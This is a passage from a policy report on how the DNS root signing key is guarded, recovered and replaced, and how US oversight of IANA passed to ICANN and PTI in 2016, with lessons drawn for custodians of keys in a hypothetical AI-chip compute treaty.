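Where the holders live therefore matters, although the formula does not account for it. As of late 2026, IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 people from 17 countries, and no country has more than one crypto officer at either facility. This protects well against a government acting alone through its own residents, but less well against an alliance. Residents of NATO countries hold three of the seven officer seats in Virginia (Sweden, Czechia and the United States) and three of the seven in California (Germany, Sweden and Iceland), and three officers at either facility are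 enough to activate the key. They also hold four of the share holder seats, one short of the threshold. The last officer from Russia left in 2023, and China has one share holder but no officer.

Nothing suggests that NATO governments have tried to use these seats, and the officers serve as individuals who could refuse. But a rival planning for the worst would assume that those governments could use them. Raising the threshold from three to four would reassure the rival only until the next vacancy, while requiring consent from holders on both sides would still work after the membership changed.

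## What has gone wrong with the root key, and what prevented worse?

No one is known to have stolen the root key or used it for forgery since it began signing the root zone in July 2010. The problems so far have threatened the key's availability rather than its secrecy: a jammed safe, a pandemic, resolvers that were slow to adopt a new key, and a manufacturer that stopped making the device PTI kept the key in.

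### Two ceremonies in 2020

PTI had planned its 40th key ceremony for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo, to sign Verisign's keys for April to June. The day before, staff were about to fit a new lock to a safe but could not open it. The existing lock registered the right combination, but the bolt did not retract. *Root KSK Management in 2020*, by PTI's president (Davies, 2020), lists the questions staff faced. They had to work out whether the controller had misdialled, which makes such locks impose longer and longer waits, whether drilling would make matters worse, since both the lock and the safe resist tampering, and whether they could finish before the crypto officers had to fly home.

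A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* reports that staff guarded the facility in shifts while he worked. The ceremony took place that weekend, four days late by Davies's count. In ten years, PTI had never needed the spare day it reserves after each ceremony. Users noticed nothing, because the new quarter was still more than six weeks away. If the drilling had failed, PTI could have moved the ceremony to Virginia, where it keeps a complete replica of the facility, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020).

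The incident also showed roughly how hard the safe is to break into. A professional working with the owner's permission needed 20 hours to open it, so a burglar could hardly get through the door unnoticed. The door doesn't protect against PTI's own staff in the same way, because they normally open it with the combination.

The next ceremony was due in Virginia on 23 April 2020, when hardly anyone could fly. ICANN's board resolution of 16 April, *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), ranked four options.

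| Option | Who would take part | When ICANN would give up on it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Staff and at least three officers, in Virginia as planned | When PTI's president lost confidence in the date |
| B | Staff and the three Virginia officers who lived in the United States | If no ceremony was possible by 8 May |
| C | Only staff from the Los Angeles area, in El Segundo | If no ceremony was possible by 19 June |
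| D | Nobody: ICANN would stop signing the root zone | Last resort |

Without a ceremony, validation would have started to fail in July 2020. Option D would have meant asking resolver operators worldwide to switch validation off before then. The board expected that many would not do so in time, causing widespread outages.

ICANN chose option C. Four of the seven El Segundo officers wrapped the metal keys to their deposit boxes in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent them to four different staff members. Nobody opened the bags until the ceremony, so each officer could see on screen that the key had arrived in the condition they had sent it. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) reports that seven people were in the building. The officers followed from home on a private video call, where they could interrupt, and the auditor also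 watched remotely.

The staff signed nine months of material instead of three, enough to last until the end of March 2021. ICANN kept the later sets and released them one quarter at a time. PTI's key manager, Pavez (2020), recorded handing the last set to Verisign on 16 November. If ICANN had handed over all nine months in April, then for the rest of the year PTI could not have stopped Verisign by refusing to sign its next key.

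PTI planned to use the same format again in February 2021, with seven local staff and another nine months of signatures (Pavez, 2020, *KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan*). Until normal ceremonies returned in 2022, the officers had to judge the state of the seals largely through PTI's own cameras.

Much of this depended on goodwill. Each officer sent a key voluntarily. ICANN also needed other people's permission to enter its own vault. The board noted that the company that runs the building might close it and that governments might restrict travel or gatherings. ICANN discussed special guidance on access with the US government, and The Register reported that IANA had to get a waiver. Such permission is a formality when the parties are friendly, but under a treaty, a host state could use a health order as a pretext to keep the other side's inspectors away from a key.

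IANA (2026) reports that the audit for the year to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without exceptions, a run that includes both pandemic years. But PTI's policy committee, which consists of PTI and ICANN people, had revised the rules on 6 April 2020, seventeen days before the staff-only ceremony, so the ceremony complied with them. A rival has less reason to trust a clean audit if the audited body can rewrite its emergency rules quickly and on its own, so a treaty should require both sides to consent to such changes.

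### Opening the boxes without the officers

If the officers had been unreachable, PTI's staff could have held the ceremony without them. According to ICANN's board resolution, the two facilities were "expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies" in a disaster. IANA requires each facility to store everything needed to activate the HSM, so only the officers' metal keys are kept elsewhere, and staff can drill the locks open without them.

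IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) sets out the steps for a case in which the officers cannot come but at least one facility is open:

1. PTI tells the officers that it has to hold a ceremony, and postpones it if the existing signatures last long enough.
2. If they don't, and there is time, the officers send their metal keys to PTI in sealed packages.
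3. Otherwise staff drill the boxes open, film what they do and sign statements about it.
4. They check the hashes of Verisign's request, sign it and send back the result.
5. Once enough officers can travel, PTI holds an extra ceremony and gives them keys to new locks.

If both facilities are closed, staff create a temporary root key in another hardware security module (HSM) at a different site and publish it. Staff can also drill the boxes open. Davies mentions that they had already drilled two whose holders had resigned.

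The three-of-seven rule therefore restrains PTI only while PTI follows its own procedures. After checking the bags at the 23rd ceremony, Kolkman (2015) wrote in *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony* that ICANN's staff could drill the boxes, rip the bags and activate the HSM. He saw the officers' job as verifying that nobody had done so. Davies explains that the design aims mainly to stop undetected access, because PTI can replace the key if it learns of a break-in.

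### When is it enough to reveal misuse?

A safeguard prevents misuse if those attempting it cannot use the key without someone else's consent, and reveals misuse if they can use the key but leave traces that others will find. The ceremony does a good deal to prevent misuse by outsiders and small groups of dishonest staff. If PTI as a whole, or the United States acting through PTI, misused the key, the ceremony could only reveal it, and might not, because PTI also runs the cameras and keeps the logs. PTI would find it hardest to fake the officers' own inspection of the bags.

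This is probably enough for the internet, because any victim who kept a false answer would have proof of the forgery, and PTI could replace the key.

Under an AI treaty, how often outsiders need to inspect the seals depends on how much harm a state can do between inspections. Suppose the verification body keeps its evidence-signing key in State A, under the same routine as the root key, and outsiders inspect the seals every six months. The day after an inspection, A breaks in and signs false records showing that all 100,000 of its chips are complying. At the rates in the running example, the chips reach the agreed limit in 29 days, so A can finish six forbidden training runs before the next inspection, unless another check exposes it. To catch the first run in progress, inspectors would have to come less than 29 days apart. If A diverted only a tenth of its chips, the run would take 290 days,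 and a six-monthly inspection would catch it before it finished.

More frequent visits don't help protect a decryption key, because even an immediate alarm comes too late. The host must therefore never have a working set of credentials in the building, however good the seals are. PTI's recovery shares come closer to meeting this requirement than the officers' cards do, because they are kept where PTI's staff cannot get to them by drilling.

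If the holder of a permission key withholds licences, State B will know without checking any seals. It will urgently need another way to get the licences.

Someone also has to act on the discovery, and for the root key that is again largely PTI. The committee that revised the rules in 2020 would also decide on an emergency replacement, and Verisign has only an advisory role, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025). A treaty could instead suspend the key automatically when a seal is broken, and let either side stop accepting the key's signatures without asking the host. The automatic suspension should not apply to permission keys, because anyone who could cut a bag open could then shut down a data centre.

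### Replacing the key in 2017 and 2018

Revealing misuse can be enough only if the world's resolvers accept a replacement key in time. PTI generated the second root key, KSK-2017, in October 2016. Verisign published it in the root zone on 11 July 2017, and it was due to replace the first key three months later. The automatic update takes 30 days, and nobody had tried it with the real root.

Verisign could watch resolvers adopt the new key because a new feature let them report which root keys they trusted. One of its engineers wrote in CircleID (2017) that the number of resolvers that knew only the old key dropped sharply on 10 August, exactly 30 days after the new key's publication. But in September, 6 to 8 per cent of those reporting still had not picked up the new key, and they would have been unable to look up any domain name on the day of the change. ICANN postponed the change on 27 September,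 two weeks before it was due. It had no need to hurry because the old key was still secure.

The data were messy. Some resolvers reported keys that had never existed in the root, and others alternated between answers, possibly because several machines shared one address (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*). Verisign and ICANN spent the extra year tracing software makers and operators who had neglected the update. KSK-2017 took over on 11 October 2018 with few disruptions. Old settings can last for years, though. In July 2026, about 3.5 per cent of reporting resolvers still listed the first root key, which PTI had revoked in 2019.

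### A supplier leaves the market

On 13 April 2023, two weeks before PTI was to generate the third root key, IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) announced that the maker of its HSMs was leaving the business and would offer no successor. The device, called the Keyper, could not export the key to another manufacturer's HSM. This restriction makes the key harder to steal, but it also meant PTI could not change suppliers without changing the key that every validating resolver depends on.

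Strict security rules had helped create this dependence. The US government's contract for the IANA functions required an HSM certified to the highest level of the American standard, and the Keyper was the only practical device that qualified. ICANN had once before replaced PTI's machines with a newer model from the same vendor, partly for that reason and partly because the new model could import the existing key.

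PTI generated the planned key, KSK-2023, anyway as a fallback and bought spare Keypers. The spares gave it time to choose a replacement device, and it abandoned KSK-2023 without using it. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) attributes the choice of a Thales device to its display, which shows observers what the device is doing, and its ability to back up keys to a dedicated HSM. PTI generated KSK-2024 on the new device a year after learning of the problem.

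The Thales device has a lower certification. The higher level requires sensors that erase the key if somebody opens the case, even with the power off, and these sensors need a battery, which can fail. ICANN decided that it could do without them, because it would respond the same way with either device if intruders ever reached the HSM. This is reasonable for a signing key that PTI can replace, but it would be a mistake for a decryption key, because the secrets might be gone before anyone responded, and a device that erased itself could have saved them.

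Cards for the Virginia and California facilities used to carry different credentials. With the new device, they carry the same ones, and only the metal keys to the deposit boxes tie an officer to one site.

Verisign had the same problem because it used the same discontinued product for the zone signing key. It also chose Thales and planned to start signing with the new equipment on 1 July 2025 (Wessels, 2025, *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*). A serious flaw in one manufacturer's products could therefore expose both of the root's keys, even though separate organisations hold them.

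### The change of October 2026 and the next one

PTI had meant to change the key again in 2021, but the pandemic and then the HSMs delayed this by five years. One benefit of the delay was that KSK-2024 spent 21 months in the root zone before it had to sign anything. Wessels and Arends found that more than 95 per cent of reporting resolvers had the new key after about 500 days. This is a share of resolvers, so it doesn't show how many users depended on the rest.

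The root key change on 11 October 2026 caused no publicly known major outage, according to *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a report in the German newsletter Domain Brief. One administrator wrote that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer find signed domains, so messages piled up. The owner of an ASUS router found that its software had only the old key. Resolvers may store the old key list for up to two days, so some failures appeared late.

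PTI will revoke KSK-2017 on 11 January 2027, as JPRS confirms, and remove it from the root zone on 22 March, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. The next change, starting in the second quarter of 2027, will replace the signature method as well as the key. The root has always used RSA, and ICANN wants to move to ECDSA, whose shorter signatures make answers smaller. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) describes a period of about two years in which the root zone contains both kinds of key.

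Answers with two signatures are larger, so Verisign's RSA key has to shrink from 2,048 to 1,536 bits while double signing lasts. Several commenters objected that this weakens the root. ICANN replied that each such key is published for only about 110 days, too short a time for anyone to break it with current methods. Its security advisers agreed that the reduction was sensible, but asked for an independent estimate of what an attack would cost.

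The advisers also wanted ICANN to move between stages when measurements showed that resolvers were ready, rather than on fixed dates. ICANN refused because the measurements are unreliable. After it revoked the first key, reliance on that key seemed to fall and then slowly rose again. A treaty body could check readiness more easily, because it would have a register of every chip that needs the new key and could request a signed confirmation from each one. Nobody has a list of the world's resolvers.

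### Reserves, spare sites and second suppliers

The nine months of signatures made in 2020 were a reserve that could be stolen before use. A thief could not alter a pre-signed set, but each set authenticates a future Verisign key. If the thief also obtained that key, PTI could not revoke its signature without replacing the root key. IANA's rules normally forbid signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. In an emergency, PTI may make signatures with later expiry dates if Verisign consents, but it must withhold them until their expiry is no more than 180 days away.

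During a key change, ICANN also prepares sets for continuing the change, pausing it and reversing it. A commenter on the 2026 plan called the sets for reversing it "cryptographic stockpiling", and others feared that someone might replay an old set after ICANN had moved on. ICANN answered that it already works this way and said it would consider the concern about replay. Its security advisers support the fallback sets, and theirs seems the better view, since every signature the key makes is public.

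How large a reserve is safe depends on what the treaty key is used for. A key that signs evidence can have no reserve, since signing next month's inspection result now would certify it before anyone knew what it was. For a permission key, a reserve of licences protects State B from a custodian who stops work, but it also lets B leave the agreement and keep computing. With nine months of licences, B's 100,000 chips could complete nine forbidden runs. Three weeks of licences would have covered a delay like that of the jammed safe, but would run out before the first run finished. Somebody other than B could also keep the reserve and release it week by week, much as ICANN did with its quarterly sets.

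Three weeks would not have covered the pandemic. To keep working through a disruption that long, a treaty body needs sites that its people can reach. PTI's two facilities protect it against a fire or a broken lock, but one government can close both. Davies (2020), in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, considers adding sites elsewhere. Each one costs money, needs staff nearby and gives attackers another target. Adding sites also lengthens the time between visits to each. With four ceremonies a year, each site is visited every six months if there are two, but only once a year if there are four. A treaty body can avoid such long gaps by inspecting its sites more often than it uses them. Davies calls the worldwide dispersal of roles "your worst enemy" in recovering from a travel ban, so some of the treaty body's key holders should live near its sites. Each side could station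 a few within driving distance of every site.

The changes of 2018 and 2026 went well partly because resolvers had the new key long before they needed it. PTI's emergency plan allows only 30 days' notice, and 6 to 8 per cent of reporting resolvers were still unprepared after more than twice that time in 2017. If the old key were lost completely, the automatic update would fail, because it relies on the old key's signature, and operators would have to install the new key by hand. A standby key that resolvers already trust solves this if it is stored away from the main one. The root will have no standby key for a while after January 2027, until ICANN introduces the ECDSA key. AI chips should accept at least two permission keys from the day they leave the factory, because if a chip accepts only one key and that key is lost, the chip cannot verify a message telling it to trust another.

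A treaty body should also qualify at least two HSM manufacturers from the start and avoid writing a standard that only one can meet. Rivals may well disagree about which manufacturers are trustworthy. If they divide a key between them, each can keep its share in a device it chooses, and one manufacturer's failure then leaves the other side's share intact.

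## How did the United States give up its oversight of the root, and what replaced it?

Both root key facilities are in the United States because the internet grew out of a network that the US Department of Defense created. Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, kept that network's lists of names and numbers. His authority came from the trust of a small circle of engineers, as the law professor Joanna Kulesza recalls in CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root*. No statute gave the US government authority over domain names.

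In June 1998 the US Commerce Department published a policy statement, known as the White Paper, calling for a private non-profit to take over the work. It set a deadline of 30 September 2000 for the government to end its oversight. ICANN opened in California in autumn 1998, but the government kept its oversight role until 30 September 2016, sixteen years after the deadline.

The United States kept its oversight of the root through a contract under which ICANN performed the IANA functions, the work that PTI does now. ICANN (2001) published an early version of the contract, which aimed to keep these services continuous and stable. The customer was the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. Whenever ICANN wanted to change the root zone, NTIA checked that it had followed the agreed procedures and then authorised Verisign to make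 the change. NTIA never refused a change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, a September 2016 briefing for Congress.

The contract's end date gave NTIA more leverage, because it could then change the requirements, extend ICANN's contract or invite other bidders. In 2012 it cancelled a first round of bidding because no proposal met its requirements, according to an unsigned BTW Media commentary on the transition. ICANN won the second round, with a contract for up to seven years (Intellectual Property Watch, *US Awards Contract For Key Internet Function To ICANN*, 2012).

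### Why Washington ruled out a government-led successor

Russia and China wanted governments to run the system jointly. India proposed a UN committee for internet policy in 2011. In December 2012, at a Dubai conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, Russia, China and several Arab states circulated a text that would have given every state an equal right to manage internet names and addresses. They withdrew it after other states objected. These governments had a reasonable complaint, since every country relied on a list that the US Commerce Department approved.

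American officials feared that a UN body would give governments that censor their own networks a say over everyone else's. They preferred the "multistakeholder model", in which companies, engineers, campaign groups and governments settle policy together and no government has final authority. But the United States was badly placed to argue for this model because, as supporters of the transition told Congress, it opposed government control of the internet in every international forum while exercising such control through its own contract.

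In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance gave foreign critics of US oversight new support. That October, the organisations that coordinate the internet's technical work called for ICANN and the IANA functions to become global more quickly. On 14 March 2014, NTIA announced that it would give up its role if ICANN could arrange a suitable replacement. The replacement plan had to have broad support, strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure, satisfy the customers of the IANA functions and keep the internet open. NTIA would also reject any plan that put a government or an intergovernmental organisation in NTIA's place.

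According to NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016), the agency's role was "largely clerical" but irritated foreign governments, whose calls for a UN takeover would grow louder if the United States kept the role. Giving up the contract would therefore weaken the case for a UN takeover, the outcome Washington liked least. The ban on a government-led body also helped politically at home. One member of Congress whose reaction ICANN (2014) collected insisted that the contract must never pass to a government.

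CircleID (2014) reported that the ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, welcomed the announcement. It also quoted Milton Mueller, a professor at Syracuse University, who warned that ICANN, like all organisations, wanted autonomy, and that the internet community would need "countervailing forces" to keep it in check. Most of the work over the next two years went into designing these checks.

### The proposal and its opponents

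The IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group, which had 30 members from 13 communities, asked the main users of the IANA functions to write their own parts of the plan. Its *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal* (2015) combines the results. The people who handle internet addresses and protocol numbers finished their parts in January 2015, because outside bodies already oversaw that work under agreements with ICANN.

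The plan for domain names took longer. ICANN did that work itself, for the US government, and the drafters disagreed about who should be the customer once the government left. Some wanted a new outside organisation to hold the contract, while others wanted ICANN to hold it under stricter rules. They compromised by moving the staff into an affiliate, PTI, and making ICANN its customer. ICANN's board sent the plan to NTIA on 10 March 2016, and NTIA approved it on 9 June. Meanwhile, ICANN and Verisign ran a second root zone system alongside the real one for 90 days to show that they could produce the zone without NTIA's approval.

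Opponents in Congress called NTIA's role a backstop in case ICANN went bankrupt or fell under someone's control. They feared that authoritarian governments would gain influence without it, and they worried about .mil and .gov, which the US government had always controlled without a contract. Some accepted the transition in principle but wanted to delay it, because the United States could not take its role back if the new arrangements failed. Others argued that the contract was government property, which only Congress can give away under the US Constitution. NTIA replied that the contract involved no property, and that an agency's freedom to buy a service includes the freedom to stop buying it.

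NTIA and ICANN exchanged letters about .mil and .gov, in which ICANN agreed to change nothing about either domain without the government's written approval. NTIA refused a trial period, arguing that the new powers were a last resort and that nobody could usefully test powers everyone hoped never to use. That argument is fair, but the refusal meant that the United States gave up its leverage before anyone knew whether the replacement worked.

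In June 2015 the House voted 378 to 25 for a bill giving Congress 30 legislative days to review the plan, but the bill never became law. Congress did bar NTIA from spending money in the 2015 and 2016 fiscal years on giving up its role. The second ban ended on 30 September 2016, and a House committee tried to renew it for 2017. Senator Ted Cruz proposed requiring a new law before NTIA could leave. NTIA could leave by letting a contract lapse, so its opponents had to pass legislation to stop it, and they ran out of time.

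Two days before the deadline, the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas asked a federal court in Texas to stop the contract from expiring. They repeated the property argument and added that ICANN might restrict free speech or interfere with .gov. The judge refused on 30 September, and the contract ended that night.

### PTI and the bodies that watch it

Little changed for IANA's customers on 1 October. IANA (2016) told them that the same staff would process their requests on the same website, and that the US government's approval of root zone changes was being phased out. Four bodies now share the work of running and supervising the naming function.

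| Body | Who takes part | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTI | Staff who previously worked in ICANN's IANA department | Run the IANA functions | Set the policies it applies |
| Customer Standing Committee | Domain registries, with liaisons from other groups | Monitor the service and press PTI to correct faults | Start a change of operator |
| Function review team | Members from across ICANN's community | Examine PTI about every five years and recommend changes | Put its recommendations into effect |
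| Empowered Community | Bodies for address registries, country-code domains, generic domains, individual users and governments | Block budgets and bylaw changes, and remove directors | Manage PTI or choose its successor |

PTI is legally separate from ICANN but hardly independent of it. BTW Media points out that ICANN is PTI's only member, elects all five of its directors and pays its bills. Three of the directors work for ICANN or PTI. Under ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016), ICANN is also PTI's customer, so it would have to enforce the contract against its own affiliate. PTI's duties depend on ICANN providing the necessary staff and money. If PTI failed because ICANN had underfunded it, ICANN would have caused the breach it was responsible for enforcing against. The registries that rely on the service cannot sue in ICANN's place, because the contract gives no rights to third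 parties.

The five regional address registries got a stronger position than the domain registries. Because there are so few of them, they could sign a contract with ICANN themselves and keep the right to choose another operator. The many domain registries have no single organisation that could sign for all of them.

The Empowered Community gives legal form to Mueller's countervailing force. It is an unincorporated association under California law that acts on the instructions of its five member bodies. It can reject ICANN's budgets and strategic plans, remove one director or the whole board, inspect the accounts and start a binding independent review. It can also reject changes to ordinary bylaws, while changes to fundamental bylaws need both its approval and three-quarters of the board's votes. A draft of the new bylaws (ICANN, 2016) also let it stop ICANN from giving up its membership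 of PTI or selling PTI's assets outside the agreed procedure.

Governments gained little power. They advise ICANN through a committee, and ICANN's board needs 60 per cent of its votes to reject their unanimous advice, but a single government's objection removes that requirement. The committee is one of the five members of the Empowered Community, but it cannot use the community's powers alone, and it may not take part when the others challenge a board decision based on its advice. NTIA (2016) reported that a panel of corporate governance experts considered a takeover by governments or companies "extremely remote". NTIA had chosen the panel, but nothing since suggests that the experts were wrong.

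Some of these powers might not survive a lawsuit. In the comments under Kulesza's article, Karl Auerbach, a California lawyer who once sat on ICANN's board and successfully sued it for access to its accounts, argues that California law makes directors ultimately responsible for a company. He thinks an outside group may be able to replace directors but has little power to overturn their decisions. John Curran, who heads the North American address registry and says he is no lawyer, answers that several legal reviews supported the design and that ICANN's directors treat it as binding. The two disagree least about the power to appoint and remove directors, which makes it the community's safest power. The budget veto looks more vulnerable to a legal challenge, but the community could still remove directors who ignored it.

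### Replacing PTI after a serious failure

Suppose that PTI, under political pressure, stops processing valid requests from one country's domain registry. The servers for that country's domain change, but the root zone still lists the old ones, and its websites gradually become unreachable. The registry wants another organisation to take over PTI's job. It would have to go through the following steps:

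1. The registry complains to PTI's staff, then to its management and then to ICANN's ombudsman. Once management is involved, PTI must tell the Customer Standing Committee.
2. If that fails, the registry can ask for mediation, which takes place in Los Angeles unless everyone agrees on somewhere else. The committee examines whether the fault is persistent or systemic. If so, it starts an agreed repair procedure with PTI.
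3. If the repairs fail, the committee refers the case to two councils, one for country-code domains and one for generic domains. Both must approve a special review by large majorities.
4. The review team investigates. If it concludes that ICANN should consider another operator, it recommends a separation working group. Both councils must approve the group by large majorities, and ICANN's board decides after public comment.
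5. The working group investigates again, invites bids and recommends a successor.
6. Both councils and the board must approve the recommendation, after more public comment. The Empowered Community can challenge the board if it resists.
7. ICANN signs a contract with the successor and pays for the move, and PTI has to help with the transfer.

The two councils vote three times each and the board votes twice, so a change needs eight approvals. If each approval independently had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, all eight would succeed only 43 per cent of the time. The real probability would be higher, since a council that has voted for a review because of a scandal will probably vote for its results. But PTI and its defenders get several opportunities to argue that the fault is minor, that repairs are working or that a change would be too risky.

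NTIA could have dealt with the same failure alone by demanding records from ICANN, telling it what to correct, and declining to extend the contract if nothing improved. Finding a new operator would still have taken months, and NTIA might have hesitated to disturb a system that the whole world used. NTIA never replaced ICANN, but ICANN knew which office would decide whether it kept the work and when that decision would come.

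The new contract, with PTI, renews automatically every five years unless all the necessary bodies agree to stop it, whereas NTIA's contract ended unless NTIA renewed it. Under its terms, the PTI contract renewed in October 2021 and again in October 2026. To decline another term, ICANN must give twelve months' notice, which it can do only after an approved review or separation recommendation.

BTW Media argues that the designers accepted slow action in order to prevent a single government from abusing the power to replace the operator. This was probably a good trade-off for the root zone, because PTI's work is public and its customers broadly agree on what good service is. The councils would quickly agree to act on a complete breakdown, but they would find it much harder to act on a slow decline or a favour done quietly for one government.

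### Which of the new powers anyone has used

The Empowered Community isn't known to have rejected a budget or removed a director, and nobody has tried to separate PTI from ICANN. The five-yearly reviews have gone smoothly, and the second, in 2025, found no fault in PTI's performance that called for structural change. *IANA Naming Function Review 2* (Heineman and Koch, 2025) lists four recommendations. One was to publish the amended contract, or at least a clear guide to the changes. Two others would take detailed rules about signing the root zone out of the contract and identify who has authority over them. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)* records that the board approved all four in September 2025 and that work on them began in 2026.

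Changes to fundamental bylaws cannot take effect without the community's approval, and the community has voted on such changes. The Number Resource Organization, which represents the five regional address registries, announced one such process in November 2024. Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026), dated 3 July, shows that four of the five member bodies approved new timetables for PTI's oversight. The governments' committee is not among the four. The new timetables make reviews less frequent. According to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews*, reviews of the Customer Standing Committee's effectiveness will take place every five years instead of every three, and the five years between reviews of PTI will start from the previous review team's final report instead of its first meeting.

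One member body, the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents individual internet users, tried to use the power of rejection. ICANN's bylaws require regular reviews of its accountability, security and registration data, separate from the reviews of PTI. All three were overdue by 2026, and on 3 May the board approved an amendment that would let it suspend them for up to two more years. ALAC petitioned to reject the amendment. According to its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), the last accountability report came out in May 2020, and under the amendment the next might not come out until September 2029.

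To go further, the petition needed support from at least one of the other four bodies. Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) records that none had supported it by 9 June, eight days after the committee sent it. A petition the year before, to restart the accountability review, had also failed, and the committee complains that the other bodies dismissed it without explanation. They may have thought the pause sensible, since ICANN's community was already redesigning the whole system of reviews. But an ordinary bylaw change takes effect unless the community rejects it, so the board did not need the other bodies' approval.

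This episode is a poor sign for the backstop that replaced NTIA. The 2016 drafters promised regular outside scrutiny of ICANN, but ten years later the board could postpone it even though one of the five bodies was strongly opposed. The bodies with the power to object had other work to do. Nobody had captured ICANN, and no government was involved.

### What stayed under American influence

ICANN and PTI are both California non-profits, and the transition plan deliberately kept ICANN's legal home there, so American courts can still give orders to both. In 2016, people who had won terrorism judgments against Iran asked a federal appeals court in Washington to award them control of .ir, Iran's domain. The court reassuringly refused, because the transfer would have harmed others who relied on the system, but an American court had still decided the future of another country's domain.

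As an American organisation, ICANN also needs a licence from the US Treasury for many dealings with people in countries under US sanctions. It has received such licences, but another administration could refuse them or attach conditions.

Verisign also kept its role, under a contract with ICANN dated 28 September 2016, two days before NTIA's authority ended. PTI may take over this work only if ICANN authorises it. Several root server operators are also American, including parts of the US military.

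The contract between ICANN and PTI requires PTI to be wholly US-owned, to be incorporated in California, and to keep all its primary operations and systems in the United States. The naming function must also have at least two widely separated backup sites within the country. The US government's own contract had a similar rule, and the drafters carried it over even though the government was leaving. The government isn't a party to the new contract and can't formally veto the removal of these clauses, but they were still in place ten years later.

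In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a community representative suggests considering key facilities near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore, because the US government could prevent all the representatives from reaching the two existing ones.

A site in Geneva would help if American police locked both existing buildings or an American travel ban kept the officers out. It would help much less if a California court ordered PTI not to use the key, because the order would bind PTI's staff wherever they were. To avoid this, the internet community would have to give the foreign site to an organisation outside American jurisdiction, with its own staff and the authority to act without PTI. That would provide a backup against American obstruction, but it would also create a new possible source of forgery, because the organisation could sign on its own.

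### A handover, or old leverage in a new form?

The United States gave up its power to block changes to the root zone, which a president could have used to punish a country by telling NTIA not to approve that country's next change. It also gave up the power to decide who performs the IANA functions. It did this voluntarily, against strong opposition in Congress, and the root zone kept working. When Ukraine asked ICANN in 2022 to cut off Russia's domains, ICANN could refuse as an organisation that no longer worked for the US government.

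A sceptic would answer that the United States gave up a veto it had never used and kept the powers that would matter in a crisis. It also set the conditions for its own replacement. Russia and China wanted an equal share in the oversight, but they got only the seats they already had on an advisory committee. The United States could still reach PTI and both facilities as easily as in 2015 if it decided to take the root key by force or by court order.

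The sceptic seems right about a crisis, but the handover did reduce US control in ordinary times. To interfere now, the US government would need a law, a sanctions order or a lawsuit, all slower and more visible than a Commerce Department official withholding approval. That protects the root well against petty interference, but it would not reassure a state that expected serious conflict with the United States.

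The best protection against abuse of the root comes from outside the bylaws, because other countries could point their resolvers to a different root if the United States misused this one. Auerbach notes that other root systems have existed and can work, and that people have had little reason to switch because the main one runs so well. Switching would be painful and would split the internet, but the threat of it gives any American government a strong reason to leave the root alone. Owners of AI chips that run only with permission from a single key could not switch to another authority if that key is fixed in the hardware. Whoever controls the holder of the key therefore has far more power than the United States has over the root.

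### What two equal states could copy

State A and State B could borrow several clauses from PTI's contract almost unchanged. PTI's staff may not campaign for changes to the policies they apply, and the people who guard a treaty's keys should likewise not help decide what counts as a violation. PTI must keep serving a registry while it is in a contractual dispute with ICANN. A permission key needs the same rule, but with a time limit. Otherwise, B could break the agreement and keep its chips running by prolonging the dispute.

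PTI also has to maintain a plan for handing its work to a successor and review that plan every year. As a further safeguard, the address registries asked that the IANA trademarks and website address belong to someone other than the operator. The trust that holds intellectual property for the internet's main standards body now licenses them to ICANN. An operator that loses the contract therefore can't keep the address that everyone uses. For a treaty body, the equivalent is a successor whose key the chips already accept. If A and B tested that successor alongside the custodian for 90 days, as ICANN and Verisign did with the root zone, they would find out whether it could take over.

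States A and B could not copy the American transition, in which one state held the power, set the terms and decided when they had been met. If A held the treaty's keys first and promised to pass them to a neutral body later, B would have to trust A's timetable, and the American timetable slipped by sixteen years. Even if A's government meant to keep its promise, its legislature might forbid it to spend money on the handover. B would therefore need the neutral body to be in place before any key was used.

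The voting rules would not suit a two-party agreement either. The Empowered Community works, as far as it does, because its five members usually want the same thing from the root and no single member can stop the others. With only two parties, any rule that requires more than one vote requires both. If both must agree to replace the custodian, either party can protect one that secretly favours it. Copying NTIA's contract, which ended unless the customer renewed it, would make the verification system too easy to end, because either party could close it by refusing to renew.

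A workable compromise would be for A and B to approve a successor custodian at the start and let either order the replacement, perhaps once in each five-year term. The existing custodian would carry on until the successor was ready. B could then remove a custodian it distrusted without A's consent, and neither side could deprive the treaty of a custodian.

Any such change must also be fast. ICANN's 2026 public comment period on the suspension of its reviews lasted 61 days. The separation route requires two rounds of public comment, which alone would take 122 days if each lasted that long. In the running example, A could finish four forbidden training runs on its 100,000 chips in that time.

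## Have the internet's registries stayed neutral under pressure?

The five regional address registries record which organisation holds which internet addresses. RIPE NCC, in Amsterdam, covers Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, so its members include networks in both Russia and Ukraine. AFRINIC, in Mauritius, covers Africa. Like ICANN, both are private bodies with customers in many countries, but each depends mainly on one country's courts and banks.

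### Ukraine asks for action against Russia

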